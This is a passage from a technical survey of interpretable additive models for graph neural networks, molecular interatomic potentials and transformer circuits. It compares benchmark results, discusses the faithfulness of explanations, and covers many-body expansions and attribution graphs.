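Constants could move between AMIGA's channels without a further rule. As with tabular data, centring each term prevents this, but it requires a reference distribution. AMIGA averages within each training graph first and then across graphs, so large molecules don't dominate. For example, if one molecule has two atoms, both oxygen, and another has eight, all carbon, oxygen makes up 50% of the reference rather than the 20% that pooling all atoms would give.

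The theorem states that any function $g$ of a node's attributes and motif counts has exactly one decomposition

$$g(x,c) = m + p(x) + q(c) + r(x,c)$$

in which $m$ is a constant, $p$ and $q$ average to zero, and $r$ averages to zero over either argument while the other stays fixed. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition with two groups of inputs, and the step that enforces it amounts to purification. In the example of $(3+x)(2+u)$, if $x$ and $u$ both average 0 in the reference, the effect of $x$ has a slope of 2. If both average 1, the same product becomes

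$$12 + 3(x-1) + 4(u-1) + (x-1)(u-1)$$

and the slope is 3. The channels are unique only for a given reference.

The theorem also leaves some ambiguity, because it fixes each channel as a whole but not the curves inside it. If every node belongs to as many squares as pentagons, the model can attribute the structural channel's entire effect to squares, to pentagons or to any mixture of the two. The reported contributions would still add up exactly, but a reader couldn't tell which motif matters.

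The other ambiguity comes from combinations that never occur. The reference treats attributes and motif counts as independent, so it includes hydrogen atoms in rings, which are impossible in these molecules because hydrogen forms only one bond. Two versions of AMIGA could therefore agree on every real molecule, differ on this impossible case and produce different channels. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues note that the reference contains pairs missing from the data, and they claim uniqueness for the fitted function, not for the molecules. Missing combinations in tabular data cause the same problem.

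### Is transparency free?

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reported that GNAN was "on par with black-box GNNs", and it came first or second on 9 of their 13 tasks. On Mutagenicity, its accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 69.4% for GIN, a widely used message-passing network, and 73.1% for the best model, a graph transformer. It beat every other network in the comparison at predicting three properties of small molecules from the QM9 dataset. They concluded that some real graph problems are simpler than people expect.

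Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues report different results in their comparison. The first four rows of the table show AUROC, where higher is better, and the others show mean absolute error, where lower is better.

| Dataset | GIN | GNAN | G-NAMRFF | AMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.868 | 0.751 | 0.698 | 0.828 |
| NCI1 (tumour growth) | 0.868 | 0.651 | 0.734 | 0.768 |
| PROTEINS | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.786 | 0.733 |
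| PTC-MR (cancer in rats) | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.555 | 0.574 |
| Crippen (solubility in fat) | 0.18 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| QM9-α (polarisability) | 0.44 | 2.66 | 3.46 | 3.35 |
| QM9-HOMO (an electron energy) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| QM9-μ (dipole moment) | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

AMIGA closes about two-thirds of the gap between GNAN and GIN on Mutagenicity. It beats GNAN on eight of ten datasets, including two synthetic tasks. GNAN wins on PROTEINS and QM9-α, and on PROTEINS it also beats all the black-box networks. It may win on QM9-α because its distances span the whole molecule, while AMIGA's motifs cover at most five atoms.

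GNAN no longer matches black-box networks on most of these molecules. GIN's error on the three QM9 properties is at most about 60% of GNAN's. In the rerun by Reddy and colleagues, GNAN also scored below the best black-box network on all ten datasets where it could run. The makers of rival models ran both tests and may not have trained GNAN well. Its accuracy on NCI1 was 76.9% in the original paper but 50.9%, close to guessing, in the rerun by Reddy and colleagues. However, the original comparison may have favored GNAN. If the units are the same, GIN's error on the dipole moment was 2.60 in the original paper and 0.53 in the newer test, so the original black-box networks could have performed much better.

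With only its attribute channel, which on Mutagenicity is just a weighted count of atom types, AMIGA scored 0.755, about the same as GNAN's 0.751. GNAN's distance function therefore added nothing useful to the atom counts in this comparison. Adding either the structural or the interaction channel raised AMIGA to 0.80, and adding both raised it to 0.828.

A likely reason AMIGA still trails GIN is that none of its terms contains the attributes of two atoms. The motifs ignore atom types, so the model scores a nitrogen in a nitro group for being nitrogen and for its place in the molecule, but not for having oxygen neighbours. Many-body expansions include terms that combine the attributes of two atoms.

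The two synthetic tasks test explanations as well as predictions. Each graph contains planted "houses", which are squares with a triangle on top. The model must predict the sum of the attributes inside the houses in BA-Reg 1 and the number of houses in BA-Reg 2. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well each explanation ranks the nodes in houses above the others.

| Explanation | BA-Reg 1 | BA-Reg 2 |
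|---|---|---|
| AMIGA | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GNAN | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| G-NAMRFF | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GIN with GNNExplainer | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| GIN with integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.22 |

These tasks suit AMIGA unusually well, because a house has five nodes and is one of the 29 patterns in its search. As intended, AMIGA needs the interaction channel for the sum of attributes, where that channel cuts the error from 450 to 10, and the structural channel for the count. GNAN may be better than its scores suggest if they follow the formula that credits the receiving node. GNAN also predicted both tasks badly, so it was unlikely to identify the houses.

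### Grouping attributes and graphs

Some attributes, such as the individual numbers in a 768-dimensional text embedding, are not worth separate curves. Two extensions of GNAN therefore let a single network take a group of attributes as input and produce one score for the group.

*SuperMAN* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio et al., 2025) applies the idea to medical records. Each type of blood test forms its own graph, a path of measurements in which distance is the time between two tests, so missing values don't need to be filled in. The model adds up contributions from the different types of test. Doctors can also group related types, such as markers of inflammation, and let the model mix them freely, but they then get a score only for the group. Grouping provably lets the model represent more functions. Replacing grouped attributes with single ones lowered its performance in predicting Crohn's disease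 by about 4%.

SuperMAN had the highest score on every task, by small margins. For Crohn's disease, its area under the precision-recall curve was 83.9%, against 83.4% for the next best model. For long stays in intensive care, it was 97.4% against 97.0%. However, about 93% of the patients had long stays, so even a random ranking would score about 93%.

The criticism of blurred scores does apply to SuperMAN, because the model scores each measurement by adding up everything that reaches it from other measurements. Its plots mark influential tests as signs of critical phases in a disease, but a test could be marked because of an abnormal result a week earlier, even if its own result contributed nothing.

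Kor Sade and colleagues use grouped attributes to check what a language model receives from a knowledge graph. A search step selects a subgraph of drugs, proteins and diseases related to a question. A graph network compresses this subgraph into a vector for the language model, which also receives a text description of the subgraph. They replace the graph network with a version of GNAN that treats each node's embedding as one group, so every node has an exact score, credited to the source.

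They tested the additive version on a set of biomedical questions. When the search went one step out from its starting nodes, the additive version's first answer was correct 28.5% of the time, against 29.7% for the best black-box network. When the search went up to three steps, the figures were 29.3% and 34.1%. The abstract claims that the additive version matches black-box performance. In the harder three-step setting, that is true against two of the three black-box networks, but not against GIN.

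For one question about drugs that act on the protein MAPK1, three proteins out of about 200 nodes accounted for about 60% of the total importance. But keeping only the 25 highest-scoring nodes lowered the share of correct first answers from 29.3% to 21.2% in the three-step setting. Kor Sade and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of "bridge nodes", which contribute little themselves but connect the important ones. The middle node of the three-node path is a bridge node because it receives no credit of its own, but deleting it lowers the prediction.

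The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Keeping only 25 nodes also removed most of the text that the language model reads, possibly including correct answers. The detailed analysis covers only one question. The scores are exact for the graph network's output, but they can't show what the language model does with that output.

### Networks that select a subgraph

In another family of graph networks, an extractor processes the whole graph and selects a small subgraph, and a classifier predicts from that subgraph alone. The subgraph serves as the explanation for the prediction. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the subgraph can have nothing to do with how the network reaches its prediction, even though the classifier receives no other input.

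In their example, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are unrelated to the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node as the explanation if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts "positive" from violet and "negative" from green. Every prediction is correct, but the explanation never includes a red or blue node, because the extractor determines the label itself and uses the explanation only to encode it. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way.

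They also deliberately trained networks to highlight irrelevant nodes, using three designs and four datasets. In 11 of the 12 cases, the highlighted nodes matched the chosen ones with an F1 score of at least 92%, and accuracy never fell by more than 2 points. A company could use this to hide that a model relies on a protected attribute. The problem also arose in ordinary training with strong pressure towards small explanations. On images of handwritten digits, one design highlighted background pixels while classifying 87% of the images correctly. Another design, trained on the same images, highlighted the digits, so the failure is not inevitable.

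Common checks can miss a misleading explanation like this. One check deletes everything outside the explanation and tests whether the prediction stays the same. If only the green node remains, there are no red or blue nodes to compare, so the extractor picks green again and the explanation passes. Azzolin and colleagues propose adding parts of the graph back to the explanation in many combinations and rejecting it if any of them changes the prediction. Adding the violet node and a single blue one would change the prediction, so the test would reject the green explanation. With 50 attempts per graph, this test rejected at least 94% of the planted explanations for a dataset of molecules, while a standard check that deletes the explanation itself rejected about 5%. On the red and blue graphs, the new test rejected only about half. It may also reject faithful explanations, because the partial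 graphs can look unlike anything in the training data.

Earlier work had pointed to the same weakness. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes the selected subgraphs as "trivial explanations", which only have to lead the model to the same prediction. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found that measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable, so an explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another.

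GNAN can solve the red and blue task with a rule that is visible in its bars. It can score blue as 1, red as −1 and the other colours as 0, with a distance function that makes each node ignore all the others, so that the sum is the number of blue nodes minus the number of red ones. GNAN has no extractor that could compute a decision from the whole graph and encode it in the choice of a node, because each shape function takes only one attribute of one node as input and the weights depend only on distances.

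## Symmetry and many-body terms in molecular and message-passing networks

GNAN and AMIGA predict from atom types and bonds, but a molecule's energy also depends on the positions of its atoms. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and because of this symmetry, an additive model with a separate curve for each atom's x, y and z coordinates could learn almost nothing from them.

### Why coordinates cannot have their own curves

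Suppose a continuous function of a point has the form $f(x, y, z) = a(x) + b(y) + c(z)$, and rotating the point about the origin never changes the function's value.

1. A rotation can carry a point to any other point at the same distance from the origin. So $f$ depends only on the squared distance, and we can write $f = f(0) + g(x^2 + y^2 + z^2)$ with $g(0) = 0$.
2. On the x-axis, $y$ and $z$ are zero, so $a(x) - a(0) = g(x^2)$. The same holds for $b$ and $c$ on the other axes.
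3. Adding the three gives $g(x^2 + y^2 + z^2) = g(x^2) + g(y^2) + g(z^2)$.
4. Setting $z$ to zero shows that $g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t)$ for all non-negative $s$ and $t$. The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of $s$.

The function must therefore be a constant plus a multiple of $x^2 + y^2 + z^2$. Such a function is useless for modeling interactions between atoms, which weaken with distance. Even the distance from the origin is not additive in the coordinates. With $z = 0$ and $x$ and $y$ each 0 or 1, the four-value test gives $\sqrt2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -0.59$.

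An additive model of a molecule therefore needs inputs that don't change when the molecule rotates, such as distances and angles. A water molecule has nine coordinates, but the three distances between its atoms fix its shape. The model can use a separate curve for each distance, so each curve describes one pair of atoms.

### The many-body expansion

Chemists have a standard additive model of this kind. The many-body expansion, in the form that Chong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Body-Order Paradox of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, apply to single atoms, writes the energy of $N$ atoms as

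$$E = \sum_i V^{(1)} + \sum_{i<j} V^{(2)}(r_i, r_j) + \sum_{i<j<k} V^{(3)}(r_i, r_j, r_k) + \dots + V^{(N)}$$

$V^{(1)}$ is the energy of an isolated atom. The pair term is the energy of a system of two atoms minus their isolated energies, and the triple term is the energy of a system of three atoms minus their isolated energies and pair terms. These terms are AND interactions in which masking an atom means removing it from the system. Physicists call the number of atoms in a term its body order.

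The expansion is useful only if the high orders are small, which depends on what counts as a body. With whole water molecules as bodies, force fields that stop at four bodies are accurate. With single atoms, the terms can grow instead of shrinking. Chong and colleagues explain this with a cluster in which every atom lowers the energy by the same amount. If that amount is 1, four atoms have an energy of −4 relative to isolated atoms, and the expansion gives:

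| Terms | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 | −2 | −12 |
| Triples | 4 | +3 | +12 |
| All four atoms | 1 | −4 | −4 |

An energy of −1 per atom is fully additive. The large terms appear only because an isolated atom has an energy of 0, and they would all vanish if this baseline were −1.

In quantum-mechanical calculations on clusters of eight hydrogen atoms, Chong and colleagues found the same pattern, with terms that alternate in sign and grow in size with the order. The baseline can't be the whole explanation, because forces don't depend on the energy of an isolated atom, and the many-body contributions to the forces hadn't died away by eight atoms either. Chong and colleagues trace this to correlations between electron spins across the whole cluster.

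### The atomic cluster expansion

The atomic cluster expansion (ACE), which Ralf Drautz introduced in 2019, gives each atom its own energy and expands that energy in terms of the atom's neighbours. A term with $\nu$ neighbours has body order $\nu + 1$. The model is a weighted sum of fixed functions, and training adjusts only the weights.

Going through every set of neighbours would be slow. An atom with 30 neighbours has 4,060 triples of them and 142,506 sets of five. As *Atomic Cluster Expansion* (2019) explains, the way around this is to add up the neighbours first and multiply afterwards. Let $u_j$ be an arrow of length 1 from the central atom towards neighbour $j$, and let $\theta_{jk}$ be the angle between two such arrows. Then

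$$\Big|\sum_j u_j\Big|^2 = \sum_{j,k} \cos\theta_{jk}$$

The left side takes only one pass over the neighbours to compute, yet it depends on the angle between every pair of them. It equals 1.5 for the oxygen atom in water, where the angle is 104.5°, and would be 0 if the molecule were straight. Rotating the molecule turns the summed arrow but doesn't change its length. ACE also sums over the neighbours, using a large set of functions of distance and direction, and combines products of these sums so that the result doesn't change when the molecule rotates.

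This shortcut makes the terms harder to interpret. The right side includes the cases where $j$ and $k$ are the same neighbour, which contribute 2 to the water example whatever the angle, so a function that looks like a three-body term also contains a two-body part. According to *Atomic cluster expansion of scalar, vectorial and tensorial properties* (2020), adjusting the coefficients keeps the expansion the same despite these extra cases. The model therefore loses no accuracy, but a coefficient measures a pure three-body effect only after the terms are purified.

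ACE's functions are complete, so any energy can be written as a weighted sum of them. But *Graph Atomic Cluster Expansion for semilocal interactions beyond equivariant message passing* (2023) cautions that the formula for the coefficients gives little information about how quickly the expansion converges.

### How message passing raises the order

In most message-passing networks for molecules, each message depends on only two atoms, so the network needs many layers to build up complex interactions. *MACE* (Batatia, Kovács and colleagues, 2022) uses the ACE products to build messages that depend on the receiving atom and up to three neighbours at once. After one layer, an atom's state depends jointly on up to four atoms. The second layer combines three neighbours' states, each already involving four atoms, so the number rises to $1 + 3 \times 4 = 13$. A third layer would bring it to 40. With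 two-body messages and no other nonlinearity, an atom's state after three layers depends jointly on at most four atoms.

Batatia and colleagues kept the updates linear to preserve this structure. They also read out the energy with linear functions, except after the last layer, where they used a small perceptron. The limit of 13 therefore applies to the perceptron's input, but not strictly to the energy it outputs.

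On a flexible, drug-like molecule, MACE's accuracy stopped improving after two layers, while networks with two-body messages needed up to five. This comparison may slightly overstate MACE's advantage, because the molecule is about 9 Å across and each layer reaches 5 Å, so two layers already span it. But after training at 300 K, MACE also had a lower force error at 1,200 K, 62 meV/Å against 76 for NequIP, a leading two-body network. It ran about four times as fast as the researchers' own version of NequIP.

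### Trained networks find their own expansion

A network can predict energies accurately without learning the correct many-body terms, so MACE's success doesn't show that the true terms are small. Chong and colleagues trained three networks on hydrogen clusters and computed each network's own many-body expansion. In MACE, only terms with up to four atoms contributed much. In PET, a transformer that has to learn rotational symmetry from data, the terms didn't converge, and the softmax in its attention sets no maximum order. Neither network's terms matched the quantum-mechanical ones. All three networks predicted the energy of whole clusters to within 0.025 eV per atom, but their errors averaged 0.325 eV on the smaller clusters inside them.

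This happens because, as with half-hidden prompts, fragments of a stable cluster are unlike anything in the training data. The network's predictions for them are therefore unreliable, and the expansion adds and subtracts those predictions.

When Chong and colleagues added the fragments to the training data, MACE and PET both learned the true terms. MACE's error on whole clusters then rose by a factor of 3.4, while PET's fell. PET was also the most accurate on clusters of intermediate density, which none of the networks had been trained on. The researchers conclude that body order is not an especially useful guide for designing such models. They studied only one element, which is a difficult case for the expansion.

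In *Overcoming the limitations of body-ordered potentials for atomistic machine learning*, Bigi, Domina and colleagues (2026) drop the low-order limit while keeping rotational symmetry. Each layer of their network multiplies its features by themselves six times in a row. Each multiplication doubles the order, so the layer reaches products of $2^6 = 64$ neighbours, more than an atom typically has. The researchers have yet to show that this improves predictions.

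### Relevance along walks

If isolated fragments mislead, one can instead examine the terms inside an intact system. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to graphs. The method starts from the output and divides each node's score among the nodes that sent it messages, in proportion to what they contributed. If a node with a score of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, the senders get 4 and 2. Repeating this down to the first layer gives a score to every walk, which is a sequence of nodes with one for the input and one for each layer. A walk can stay at a node or return to it.

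In *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025) used these scores to look for many-body terms in trained potentials. They summed the scores of all walks confined to the same two particles to get a two-body relevance, and did the same with three particles to get a three-body relevance. Because the output is an energy, a negative relevance means that the interaction stabilises the system. Their networks were coarse-grained, with one bead per molecule for methane and water and one per amino acid for the small protein NTL9. For the two liquids, they trained two architectures, PaiNN and SO3Net.

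In both liquids, the two-body relevance was strongly positive at very short distances, where particles should repel each other, and faded to zero at the network's cutoff. The three-body terms were close to zero for methane but substantial for water. In water, the most stabilising triples had angles of about 50 to 60 degrees, which fits molecules sitting in the gaps of water's tetrahedral structure. Other triples were destabilising and seemed to correct pair terms that were too strong. In an earlier version of the study, *Peering inside the black box*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects. Walks that stayed at a bead for a step mostly destabilised water and depended more on distance than on angle, while the other walks produced the preference for certain angles.

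The best support for these findings comes from a test that doesn't use relevance. Bonneau and colleagues fitted a model with only pair terms to each liquid, and it reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles in water wrong. The agreement between PaiNN and SO3Net is further support, though both learned from the same simulations. The relevance scores also exposed a fault that simulations with PaiNN had not shown. The model treated a few rare, tightly packed methane triples as stabilising, probably because the training data contained hardly any.

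In the folded protein, the stabilising pairs matched the contacts that hold its helix and sheets together. The researchers then replaced the leucine at position 30 with phenylalanine, a larger amino acid. This destabilised the helix, as they expected from experiments. The substitution also changed the relevance of pairs in a sheet that didn't include position 30.

Bonneau and colleagues take this last effect as a sign that the network learned real many-body interactions. It also shows that a two-body relevance is not a term of an additive model. In the many-body expansion, the pair term for two beads depends only on those two beads, so a mutation elsewhere can't change it, whereas a relevance score depends on everything around the pair, like the pixel contributions of a B-cos network. This dependence lets the method avoid the problem of isolated fragments, but it also means that the average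 curves don't add up to a model that could replace the network. The scores also don't add up exactly to the energy, because the rule is only approximate for the smooth activation function in these networks.

### What locality rules out

We can compute exact interaction terms for molecules described by their bonds. After $\ell$ layers of message passing, a node's vector depends only on nodes within $\ell$ steps. If the network then adds or averages the node vectors and applies a linear output layer, the prediction is a sum of functions, each of which depends on one such neighbourhood. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* that a set of nodes can then have a non-zero AND interaction only if the whole set fits inside some node's neighbourhood.

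In a path of five nodes with one layer, nodes 1 and 3 can interact because node 2 receives messages from both, but nodes 1 and 4 cannot because no node receives messages from both. Of the 32 possible sets of nodes, including the empty set, 16 remain. A path of $n$ nodes has $4n - 4$ remaining sets, so for 30 nodes the number falls from about a billion to 116.

GraphSHAP-IQ lists the remaining sets of nodes and runs the network once for each. Each run keeps the features of the nodes in the set, replaces those of all other nodes with the average over the graph, and leaves the edges in place. Alternating sums of the outputs give all the AND interactions, and dividing up those that involve more nodes gives exact Shapley values, or Shapley interactions up to any chosen order. For one molecule with 30 atoms, this took 7,693 runs instead of $2^{30}$.

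The table shows roughly how many times fewer runs GraphSHAP-IQ needs than a method that tries every set.

| Dataset | Average nodes | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | $10^4$ | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | $10^5$ | $10^4$ | $10^2$ |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | $10^5$ | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |
| COX2 | 41.2 | $10^9$ | $10^8$ | $10^6$ |

Graphs in PROTEINS and COX2 are about the same size, but those in PROTEINS are four times as dense, so their neighbourhoods are larger and locality excludes far fewer interactions.

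The exact terms make chemical sense. In a molecule that the network correctly called mutagenic, the interactions within the nitro groups, rather than the nitrogen atoms alone, contributed most. AMIGA has no term for such interactions. In a molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive term was the six-way interaction of the ring's carbon atoms, which a search limited to pairs or triples would miss.

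Opposite atoms in a benzene ring are three bonds apart, so a network needs three layers before any atom's representation can depend on the whole ring. Yet on the benzene dataset, one of the architectures (GIN) reached 90.5% accuracy with two layers and 90.8% with three. The network can evidently do almost as well with terms smaller than the six-way term, even though the six-way term may be the natural definition of a benzene ring.

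### Routes are not interactions

GraphSHAP-IQ and GNN-LRP can give different answers about whether nodes interact. For example, suppose a network on a path of three nodes replaces each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values, does this twice, and then adds up the results. The output is $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3$, which is additive, so GraphSHAP-IQ finds no interactions. GNN-LRP assigns half of node 1's contribution to the walk from node 1 through node 2 to node 3, which involves all three nodes.

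Both are correct, but they measure different things. The walk is a route through the graph, and removing the edge between nodes 2 and 3 would break it. GraphSHAP-IQ changes the features but keeps the edges, so it cannot detect this. In the potentials that Bonneau and colleagues studied, the strength of each connection depends on the distance between two beads, so a route through three beads depends on all three positions. But for a molecule with fixed bonds, a high score for a three-node walk is not evidence that the three atoms' features interact.

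GNN-LRP doesn't need a linear output layer or masking. The number of walks grows exponentially with depth, but they don't all have to be listed. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) adds up the scores of all walks inside a chosen part of the graph. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time, exactly for walks between single units and approximately for walks between nodes.

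### Where locality stops helping

The computation GraphSHAP-IQ requires grows at most linearly with the number of nodes but exponentially with the size of a neighbourhood. If every atom has at most four bonds, a neighbourhood contains at most 5 atoms after one layer, 21 after two and 85 after three, according to the bound given by Muschalik and colleagues. Real molecules stay well below this because many atoms have only one bond. When exact calculation requires too much computation, GraphSHAP-IQ can ignore interactions above a chosen order, which works well if most interactions are small.

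Potentials such as MACE are much harder to handle because their edges join all atoms within a few ångströms, not just bonded ones. With 30 neighbours, a single layer already leaves $2^{31}$ (about two billion) possible sets of atoms around each atom. Batatia and colleagues note that information could travel up to 30 Å in older networks with more layers, a range that includes thousands of atoms in a liquid or solid.

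A nonlinear output stage removes the guarantee even when neighbourhoods are small. Muschalik and colleagues trained two versions of a two-layer network on Mutagenicity, one with a linear output and one with a small perceptron. The two were about equally accurate, but the second had interactions between atoms that did not all lie within any single node's receptive field, because the perceptron combines information from the whole molecule after the node vectors are summed. The low-order explanations still looked similar. Many other Shapley methods for graphs assume that such distant interactions are negligible, and this experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

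Global attention removes the guarantee. When every node can attend to every other, one layer puts the whole graph in each node's neighbourhood, so any of the $2^n$ sets of nodes can interact. This also holds for an ordinary transformer on text, which is why methods like SPEX have to search for the interactions that matter.

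## Interactions between learned internal features

Words, patches and atoms are inputs that someone chose in advance. A function with many interactions in these inputs may have few in other variables. For example, $(x_1 + \dots + x_{100})^2$ has 4,950 pair interactions, but it is a single curve in the variable $u = x_1 + \dots + x_{100}$. Even a pure product becomes additive in the right variables:

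$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The product $x_1 x_2$ is an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it can also be written as $\frac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \frac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$, where each term depends on only one variable, the sum or the difference. Researchers therefore look inside trained networks for variables that let them write the computation as a sum of a few terms. These variables have no labels, so researchers also have to work out what each one means.

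### The final state is a sum

Each attention head and each perceptron in a transformer adds its output to the vector that the residual connection carries forward. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer it equals

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} a_h + \sum_{\text{layers}} m_\ell$$

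where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_h$ the output of head $h$ and $m_\ell$ the output of the perceptron in layer $\ell$. Apart from layer normalisation, the last step is linear, so the score of each possible next token splits into one contribution per component.

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer, one head and only two-dimensional vectors, so this sum can be drawn on a page. After a plus sign, the model must output the most recent even number. Its final state at the plus sign is the sum of the plus sign's starting vector, a vector from attention and a vector from the perceptron. This state falls in the region for the correct number.

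The sum is exact, but it is not an additive model of the text, because each component's output depends on the outputs of earlier ones. Switching off one head can change what later heads do, so heads can interact, as ProxySPEX found.

### Paths through a model with attention only

To get terms that depend on tokens, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers without perceptrons and ignored layer normalisation. In a one-layer model of this kind, the scores for the token after position $i$ are

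$$W_UW_E\,t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ records which token is at position $j$, $W_E$ turns it into a vector, $W^h_{OV}$ determines what head $h$ copies, and $W_U$ turns the result into scores. The attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The first term is the direct path, which depends only on the current token. Each other term is a path from one token through one head.

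Suppose the text contains "keep" and the current word is "in" or "at". Either word gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.8, and the head's output for "keep" is 3 points each for "mind" and "bay". The other tokens add nothing.

| Current word | Next word | Direct path | Path from "keep" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | mind | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| in | bay | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| at | bay | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
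| at | mind | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The correct phrases score highest, but the head also raises the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Its attention weight depends only on the earlier and current words, and the effect of attending depends only on the earlier and next words, so neither factor involves all three. The direct path can favour "mind" after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained heads.

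The number of paths grows quickly with depth. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 169 paths: one direct, 24 through a single head and 144 through a head in each layer. A 12-layer model has about 23 trillion. Even one head in a one-layer model is hard to survey, because its table of effects has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression, which we know how to interpret but which is too large for anyone to hold in mind.

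### What fixed attention patterns leave out

The paths are linear in the tokens only if the attention weights stay fixed, so researchers run the model once, record the weights and treat them as constants. The result is exact for that text but can be wrong for variations on it. In the earlier two-word example, "great, dull" scored 1.19, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With these weights fixed, "great" contributes 1.46 and "dull" −0.27, so replacing "great" with the filler word should give a score of −0.27. The actual score is −0.50. The difference, 0.23, equals the interaction measured by the four-value test.

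Fixed attention weights also don't explain why the model attended to a particular token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". With fixed weights, the explanation for the next word, "Sally", is only that "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out that a head attended to "Sally" because it came after the first "Aunt". This takes two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first record at each position which token came before it.

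### Dictionaries of learned features

Perceptrons are harder to interpret than attention heads because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of a language model's perceptrons. Its units, called features, far outnumber the neurons, but a training penalty keeps most of them inactive on any given token. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the perceptron outputs of that layer and all later ones.

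With the transcoder in place of the perceptrons, and with attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the path from one feature to another is linear. The total input to feature $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ the strength of its connection to $t$. (Starting vectors of tokens also enter the sum.) Each feature is therefore an additive model of earlier features, followed by a threshold. An attribution graph draws the features as nodes and the terms $a_s w_{s\to t}$ as edges. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG", the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a feature for saying "DAG".

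The dictionary is only approximate. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder fully replaced the 18-layer model's perceptrons, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the model was very confident, so easy predictions did not inflate this figure.

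"Error nodes", which have no explanation, add back the missing part so that a graph matches the model on one prompt. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. Experiments that switched off features moderately supported the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, but predictions of a change's effects became less accurate with each further layer.

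A transcoder can also produce a sum that is too simple. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that a transcoder can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations, which matches the outputs but misrepresents the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this chain. This failure is easy to miss because a short sum is what we want from an additive model.

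The features may also depend on the training run. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) cites a paper titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". Sparse autoencoders are a kind of dictionary, and if two dictionaries describe the same model with different features, the interactions found in that model depend partly on the dictionary.

A learned dictionary may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that ordinary neurons give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Using neurons directly would avoid the dictionary's reconstruction error, although Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons in their own comparisons.

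Later work has tried to explain the attention patterns that the original graphs treated as fixed. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, those graphs showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on that option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features. This is possible because an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors, each a sum over features, so it splits into one term per pair of features. According to Neuronpedia, researchers have since built attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Researchers have also used cross-layer transcoders to find circuits of concepts in vision transformers.

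### Bilinear layers

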